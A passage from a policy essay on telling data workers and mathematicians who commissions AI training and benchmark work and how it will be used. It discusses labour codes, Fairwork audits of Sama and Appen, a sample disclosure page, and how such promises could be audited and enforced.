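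WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya was still drafting a code of conduct for employers in 2025, with help from government ministries. Fair pay is one of its aims. Joan Kinyua of the association has called for openness about clients, but that doesn't establish what the code will require, so the code is not in the table.

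The Leiden Declaration goes further than the other codes in limiting secrecy. It says companies should respect contributors' freedom to "speak openly about corporate policies and priorities". That freedom is compatible with an NDA that covers only a benchmark's problems, but not with one that stops a mathematician from criticising the sponsor.

### Do companies follow the codes?

Partnership on AI names only DeepMind as having adopted its guidelines throughout the organisation. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how this works. Research teams submit their plans to reviewers from the company's legal, security, ethics and other teams, and must justify any departure from the guidelines. But workers must always receive a living wage and have a way to contact the researchers with questions or complaints. A worker could therefore ask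 who the client is, though the rules don't oblige anyone to answer.

DeepMind researchers who used the new process early on told the implementation team that it was efficient and made them think more about workers. Because this feedback came from researchers and not from the people doing the tasks, it is evidence that the guidelines are practical, but not that workers know more.

Fairwork interviews workers, and its scores for Sama show how much a score can depend on whether promises count. In 2023, Sama first scored 0 out of 10. Its score rose to 5 after it supplied more evidence and made 24 commitments. In 2025, Fairwork found too little evidence to confirm that Sama had carried out seven of these commitments, and gave the company a 3.

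The fall from 5 to 3 doesn't mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork had become stricter and no longer gave points for promises alone. Conditions had improved in some ways, since Sama now matched workers' contracts to the length of their projects. But Sama had refused to let the researchers visit its sites or run a company-wide survey, so they relied on 32 workers found through their own contacts and a public call.

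Appen was more cooperative and let researchers visit its site in the Philippines, where 129 of roughly 1,400 data workers answered a survey and 14 gave interviews. Fairwork (2025) gave the site 4 out of 10, a score that covers only employees there, not the remote freelancers who make up most of Appen's workforce. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including a standard process for seeking consent that was meant to help workers understand the risks.

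Fairwork doesn't test whether workers know who the client is, so a perfect Fairwork score wouldn't show that they do. Signatures on the Leiden Declaration wouldn't show it either. The declaration has 4,445 signatories, but nobody is responsible for checking what they or their industrial partners do. None of the four institutions listed as endorsing it is an AI company.

Most of the industry has not even got this far. According to CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About*, Partnership on AI and the consultancy BSR found that companies' awareness and good practice were "still nascent". Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* calls the supply chain "largely opaque and unregulated".

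### A disclosure for a mathematician

A one-page disclosure can easily fill the gaps in the codes. In the sample below, a mathematician has been asked to write problems for a benchmark. The Alder Institute, a nonprofit, and Quillon AI, a developer, are invented.

- Sponsor. Quillon AI, which makes language models, is paying for this benchmark, including your fee. The Alder Institute has hired you and runs the project.
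- Owner. The Alder Institute will own your problem and solution once it has paid you. You may use the same methods in your own research.
- Access. Quillon AI will see your problem. It will also see your solution, unless your problem goes into the holdout set. We will tell you which when we accept the problem. No other AI company will see either.
- Permitted uses. Quillon AI may test its models on your problem up to once a week, including unfinished models, and may use the scores to choose between versions. This could help it build more capable models. Nobody can say how much difference your problem will make.
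- Forbidden uses. Quillon AI may not train any model on your problem or solution. It has promised this in its contract with us. An outside auditor will check its training records once a year and publish the findings. If Quillon AI breaks the promise, it must pay you $2,000 for each problem.
- Resale. Nobody may sell or give your work to anyone else without your written consent.
- Credit. We will name you as a contributor unless you ask us not to. We will not suggest that you endorse Quillon AI.
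- Risks. This counts as paid work for an AI company, which your employer or another project may forbid.
- Secrecy. Keep the problem and solution secret until we publish them. You may tell anyone who the sponsor is, what we paid you and what these terms are.
- Changes. We will write to you at least 30 days before changing any of these terms. Your problem stays under the old terms unless you agree to the new ones. If you don't reply, we will take that as a no.
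- Withdrawal. You can withdraw your problem and keep your fee until 1 March, when we send it to Quillon AI. After that we can drop it from future tests, but we can't erase published scores or what Quillon AI has learned from it.

The line about access would have given the FrontierMath mathematicians information that several of them said they lacked. The line about permitted uses covers more than a promise not to train on the data.

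A disclosure can accurately state terms that many people would reject. If Quillon AI wanted to train on the problems and then sell them, the Alder Institute could disclose that, and the mathematician could ask for more money or decline.

### The same page for an annotator

Suppose an annotator on a platform outlines people in street video for a client that wants to stay anonymous. The disclosure's lines about ownership, access, forbidden uses, resale and secrecy need only new facts, but the other six lines need a different form.

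| Line | Annotator's version |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | A company that makes camera software ordered this task. Its customers include police forces. It has asked us not to name it. If you give us a list of companies you won't work for, we will keep their tasks from you. |
| Permitted uses | The client will use your outlines to train software that follows people through video. |
| Credit | We won't publish your name. You may describe this kind of work on your CV. |
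| Risks | About 1 clip in 200 shows someone getting hurt. You can skip any clip without losing pay or harming your rating. |
| Changes | If the client or purpose changes, we will stop the task and ask whether you want to continue. |
| Withdrawal | You can stop at any time and we will pay you for the clips you have finished. You can withdraw your outlines until we deliver them each Friday. |

The annotator gets a description of the client instead of its name. This is a real loss, but the description includes the fact most likely to change her mind, that police will use the software. "A technology company ordered this task" would also be true but almost useless to her.

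She also gets a promise that refusing a task won't lower her rating. A mathematician with a university job doesn't need this promise, but on many platforms a poor rating can cut an annotator off from later tasks. Partnership on AI already advises companies not to penalise workers, through ratings or otherwise, for refusing a task.

An annotator who does ten different tasks in a day won't read a full page of disclosure for each. The platform should put the kind of client, the purpose and the worst content they are likely to see at the top of the task page, and the rest behind a link.

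### Who could fill in the page?

The Alder Institute could fill in most of the mathematician's page from its contract with Quillon AI. Only Quillon knows how often it plans to run the test and what it will do with the scores, so the institute would have to ask.

When the work goes through a platform, the information to disclose is spread across more parties. The vendor knows the client's name and its own plans for resale, while the client knows how it will use the outlines and who buys its software. Neither may know how upsetting the clips are until someone has watched a sample. They could find out by running a pilot, which Partnership on AI recommends before every new project.

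The vendor could ask the client for this information when it takes the order, along with the format and deadline, and refuse to post the task until the client has answered every question. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) is a draft list of topics for companies to raise with vendors. Its opening questions are headed "Vetting Each Other", but almost all of them are about the vendor's wages, workers and training. A vendor needs its own list of questions for the client, starting with what the client makes, who buys it and whether the data may be resold.

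Writing the page takes little work. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* already recommends that whoever sets up a project give annotators a brief paragraph about its objectives and how the data will be used. Even if the company pays people for the time they spend reading the page, the cost is small. If 60 mathematicians earning $50 an hour each spend ten minutes on the sample, the company pays $500. It would pay the same for a thousand annotators earning $15 an hour to spend two minutes each on the short version.

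Keeping the promises is more expensive because the vendor has to track each contributor's terms through every sale. The client may also have to pay more to attract people who dislike its purpose. Jindal reports that some DeepMind researchers worried about the cost and time of following the sourcing guidelines. The company's leaders concluded that clear rules would save time and produce better data in the long run, a plausible prediction that was not based on measurement.

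### What if the client changes?

A contributor is most exposed when the client changes after she has delivered her work. If Quillon AI pulls out before the problems are finished and another developer takes its place, the Alder Institute can send everyone a new disclosure page and let them decide again. But if a rival buys Quillon AI after delivery, the rival's staff may gain access to the problems without anyone selling them. The original contract therefore has to treat a takeover as a change of access and require the new owner either to seek contributors' consent or to delete their work.

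The platform can apply new terms to an annotator's next batch without much trouble. Her earlier outlines are harder to protect, because a vendor that loses one client will want to sell finished work to another. The vendor should keep those outlines under the old terms, even if it then can't sell them.

Vendors sometimes reserve broad rights over workers' personal data because they don't know what they will want later, but they can give up those rights. During the 2025 assessment, Sama revised its consent form for personal data, removing or changing clauses that allowed wide sharing with third parties or created open-ended obligations. It also dealt with wording that suggested refusing consent might affect a worker's job.

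### When contributors can't refuse

An annotator who learns that police will use her work may still have to do it, because people who are worried about money can't easily turn down a task. At Appen's Philippine site, 36 per cent of survey respondents worried most of the time about covering their living costs, 21 per cent always worried, and only 5 per cent never did. Respondents volunteered for the survey, so the figures may not hold for the whole site.

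Workers at Sama told Fairwork that they could lose their next contract if they raised problems. Between contracts, the company "benches" workers, who wait unpaid to hear whether it will take them back. One worker said management answered calls for higher pay or shorter hours with, "You have a choice; you can quit." Disclosure doesn't give workers a better choice if they can refuse a task only by leaving the company.

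Even a right to avoid upsetting material can fail in practice. Appen gave content moderators a tool that blurs images, but its managers told Fairwork that moderators have "no choice but to unblur the image" when the blur interferes with an accurate decision.

The obvious remedy is to let people refuse a task without losing work. The vendor needs to promise in writing that nobody will punish them, and either offer a different task at the same rate or pay them until one arrives. An auditor could then compare the hours offered to people who refused with those offered to similar workers who accepted. Sama has committed to a related safeguard, keeping workers' complaints out of contract renewal decisions, though Fairwork could not yet judge whether it works.

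Collective bargaining could do more for people whom a company can easily replace. A union could negotiate the right to refuse military or police work, or keep the vendor from taking such clients. It could also learn the client's name on behalf of members who can't, and check that the description on the task page is fair. Sama introduced a policy supporting freedom of association, but by October 2025 it had recognised no independent workers' body and taken no steps towards a collective agreement. Fairwork gave it no points for representation.

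Mathematicians are harder to replace, so their professional bodies may have some influence without bargaining. The International Mathematical Union or a national society could advise members not to write problems for anyone who won't name the sponsor. The Leiden Declaration already calls on funders to consider its values when evaluating joint projects with industry, and funders could make a page like the sample a condition of a grant. These measures would miss companies that need no grant and hire mathematicians one at a time.

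### Terms that people don't understand

Workers have less reason to skip a disclosure if they are paid to read it, but payment doesn't help if the form is long or vaguely worded. Fairwork requires employers to present terms in full and in language that all workers could be expected to understand.

Vendors could test a disclosure in the same pilot that tests the instructions. A small group of annotators would read the disclosure, then say what kind of company ordered the work, what the company will do with the results, and what happens if they refuse. If many get an answer wrong, the vendor should rewrite the disclosure. The test would take a few minutes and would catch a description such as "data for improving spatial awareness" before a thousand people accepted it.

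### Promises that nobody checks

Even if OpenAI had put its promise about FrontierMath in writing, the mathematicians couldn't have checked whether it kept that promise. Labour auditors can check part of a disclosure by reading contracts, comparing them with task pages and asking workers what the vendor told them. Fairwork now certifies companies at the top of the supply chain, which are supposed to write its standards into their agreements with suppliers, and follow-up audits take place one to two years later. This approach is promising because clients have more power over vendors than workers do, but it would help with disclosure only if Fairwork's standards also required disclosure of the client and the purpose of the work.

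Checking what a developer did with the data is much harder. The developer would need to have kept records of what went into each training run, and an auditor would need to see them and search for copies and reworded versions of the problems. The auditor could probably find out whether the developer had deliberately trained on a benchmark, but would have more trouble showing that it had used the scores to steer its research, because that may leave no trace in the training data.

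Penalties help only if someone is likely to detect a breach. Suppose a developer could save $300,000 by training on 300 benchmark problems instead of buying new ones. If auditors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $600,000 for cheating to lose money on average. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $3 million.

The sample's penalty of $2,000 a problem totals $600,000 for 300 problems, which would be enough only if auditors caught more than half of breaches. The Alder Institute could ask for more, but courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. Better records and audits are therefore a safer way to strengthen the promise than a huge penalty.

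Someone must also be willing to claim the money. The Alder Institute depends on Quillon AI for funding and might prefer to settle a breach quietly. Under the sample, Quillon AI would owe the money to the mathematicians, so they would have a reason to pursue it. Their contract should say plainly that they can enforce the promise themselves. Auditors can also depend on the developer for money. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, contributors need to know that, and the auditor should publish what she found and what she could not inspect.

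Companies could also report publicly on what they tell contributors. Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), drafted for companies that use data workers, asks what share of workers they hire directly and what share come through vendors or platforms, but not how many workers know who the client is or what the work is for. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for corporate reporting that investors helped to shape, cover a company's whole value chain. If companies had to report the share of contributors who receive a full disclosure, investors could compare the figures across companies, and unions could check them by asking their members.
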